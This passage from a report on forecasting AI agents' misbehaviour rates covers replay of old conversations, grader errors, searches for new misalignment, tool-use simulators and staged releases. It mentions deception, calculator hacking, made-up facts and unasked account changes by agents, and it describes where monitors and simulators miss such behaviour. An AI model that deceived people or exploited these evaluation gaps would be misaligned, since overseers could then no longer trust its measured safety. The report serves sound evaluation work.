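In the earlier formula, the harm rate depends on the mix of situations (*d*), the agent's actions (*π*) and the harm that follows (*h*). Deployment simulation takes *d* from old conversations, samples *π* by running the new model, and replaces *h* with a grader's judgement of the reply. The method therefore needs no importance weights, and the old model need not have written anything like the new model's reply. This removes the coverage problem for actions, which dominated the office certificate, as long as the misbehaviour is in the reply itself.

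When the harm depends on what happens next, an evaluator again needs records that cover the agent's action. A grader can see that the office agent closed an account without asking, but not whether the customer wanted it closed. The evaluator could estimate the risk from records of similar closures.

Coverage also matters for the conversations themselves, because their earlier replies come from the old agent. For example, the office agent might mislead a customer in 5% of replies that follow an exaggerated claim of its own, and in 0.1% of other replies. If the old agent exaggerated in 1% of its earlier replies and the new one does so in 4%, replaying the old conversations would give an estimated rate of misleading replies of 0.15%, while the true rate in use would be about 0.30%. Simulating several turns with the new agent would correct this, but requires a model of how users respond.

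This effect seems to have been modest for ChatGPT. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. The estimated 2.5-fold limit on the error from old conversations also includes any effect of the new model's own earlier replies. Both findings come from chat, where the user reads each reply and can object. An agent that takes 200 steps before anyone looks has far more chances to get into situations that the old agent never met.

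If the same grader is used before and after release and misses a subtle kind of deception in both sets of replies, the forecast will match the measured rate, but both will be too low. A grader that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would add 10 cases per 100,000, which is more than the measured rate for five of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4. A company should therefore have people check a sample of both flagged and unflagged replies.

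### Behaviour that nobody was looking for

A forecast for 20 known behaviours gives no warning of a new one. Calculator hacking was new when it appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's tests had no category for it. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated search on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and report that it would have found the behaviour in advance. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common and already known to the team.

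The team also predicted that no new kind of misalignment would appear in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT replies more often than about once in 35,000. Its search of about 700,000 real conversations found none. The threshold is based on the size of the search, because a behaviour with that frequency would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 replies and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten such behaviours, the chance that any of them appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%. The conclusion also assumes that the search finds every behaviour that appears ten times or more, and one rediscovered example is weak evidence for that.

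Replay alone can't measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages, the limit that OpenAI gives for its experiments. At that rate, a service that handles ten million messages a day could have 50 failures a day. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling. This is a form of importance sampling, and it can miss failures that the chosen sample doesn't contain.

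Replay also can't show how people will use a new feature, such as the refund tool discussed earlier, or how they will change their requests once they learn what a new model can do. Williams and colleagues say their forecasts hold only for the mix of conversations they sampled.

### Replaying work that uses tools

OpenAI replayed coding work using a simulator, and a judge model had difficulty telling the replays from real work. Much of the simulator's realism comes from the original record. If the new agent runs the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, and for a similar command it can adapt the recorded result. It can also run some commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original record becomes less useful as the new agent departs from the old one's path. The same is true of the copied code, so the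 simulator is least reliable for the actions that make the new agent different.

A simulator can also fool the judge without predicting misbehaviour well. For example, it might convincingly report that a command succeeded when the real command would have failed. According to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a simulator in which everything works would make an agent look too safe. Access to the original record helps because the record includes the failures that actually happened.

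In the team's one direct check on rates, GPT-5.4 redid a sample of its own work inside OpenAI, and the resulting rates of misalignment were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. This supports the simulator when the old and new agents behave alike. The team also used the simulator to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5, which came out as more misaligned in most categories. That forecast is a harder test because GPT-5.5 could take paths that the records don't contain.

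### Forecasts by outsiders

An outside auditor usually has no access to a company's conversations. The WildChat experiment described earlier shows that old public chats can partly replace them, though the predictions are less accurate.

Auditors also seldom see a model's written reasoning, which the graders used to judge misaligned conduct. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error in those categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance. Seeing the reasoning probably matters more for some behaviours than others, since a made-up fact is hard to tell from an honest mistake without evidence of what the model had worked out.

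A sample of 100,000 conversations can miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs on average in 2 of every 100,000 replies, there is a 14% chance that the sample contains no example of it. It is also unclear how well WildChat would work for other companies' models, because its conversations came from people using ChatGPT. Its main advantage is that an auditor can give the same conversations to every company's model and compare the results.

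### Buying coverage with a staged release

Some of the missing evidence can come only from using the new agent. In a staged release, a company gives it a small share of real work, checks the results, and increases the share if they are good enough. Each stage adds records of the new agent's own actions and the situations they lead to, which the old agent's log could not supply.

If the office company let the new agent handle 600 requests, it would expect about six harms. Six harms in 600 requests would give a 95% upper bound of about 2% on the harm rate, compared with 4.5% in the certificate based on the log. The old agent would have caused about two harms on the same number of requests, so customers would suffer about four extra harms for the company to get the tighter bound.

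A targeted trial can require less testing. Unasked changes to accounts holding more than $10,000, which the log doesn't cover, contributed 3.17 of the certificate's 4.5 percentage points. If the company tried 100 of these changes and none caused harm, it could put an upper bound of about 3% on their risk, which would reduce their contribution to about 0.1 percentage points. But if the changes turned out to be dangerous, the trial could harm dozens of customers with large balances unless staff reversed the changes in time.

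A trial's design affects how much harm it takes to get an answer. An ordinary A/B test only compares the two agents' harm rates, but *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) builds on a method that uses the fact that the agents often take the same action. The method weights each outcome by the difference between the two agents' probabilities of the action, divided by the action's probability in the trial. If each agent handles half the requests, 30% of the office trial's requests lead to unasked changes, so each of those gets a weight of (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.30 = 1.33. Each confirmed change gets (0.50 − 0.90) / 0.70 = −0.57. The average weighted outcome estimates the difference in harm rates, which is 0.76 percentage points.

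The paper also works out which mix of actions makes the estimate most precise. For the basic version of the weighted method, these are the requirements for measuring the difference to within 0.25 points:

| Design | Requests needed | Harms during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, comparing the two averages | 16,300 | 109 |
| Even split, with weights | 6,700 | 45 |
| Most precise mix (82% unasked changes), with weights | 2,900 | 48 |

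Using the weights more than halves the harm. Choosing the most precise mix reduces the number of requests further but not the harm, because it makes the dangerous action more common. A company whose trials can injure customers should therefore minimise the expected harm needed to get an answer, rather than the number of requests.

The company also needs a rule for when to proceed. *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* proposes replacing the current policy only when a 95% lower bound on the new one's value exceeds the current one's, and collecting more data until then. In its test on the underpowered car problem, a new policy became better than the old one. Two estimators detected this by the fourth round of data, but self-normalised importance sampling had not done so after ten. A cautious rule with a poor estimator can therefore delay a better policy indefinitely. The company also has to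 allow for the number of times it checks, as with repeated certificates.

Delay is one drawback of releasing the agent in stages. The office certificate counts losses within 30 days, so the company would have to wait at least a month for each stage's result. The customers in an early stage may also differ from later ones, especially if they volunteered. Fraudsters may ignore an agent that handles 1% of requests and study it closely once it handles all of them. Choosing customers at random would make the early customers representative, but it would not stop fraudsters from adapting later, so the company would have to keep measuring losses after the last stage.

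Rare failures remain hard to find. If a failure happens once in a million requests, a first stage of 10,000 requests has a 99% chance of missing it, and the company would probably discover it only after giving the agent to everyone.
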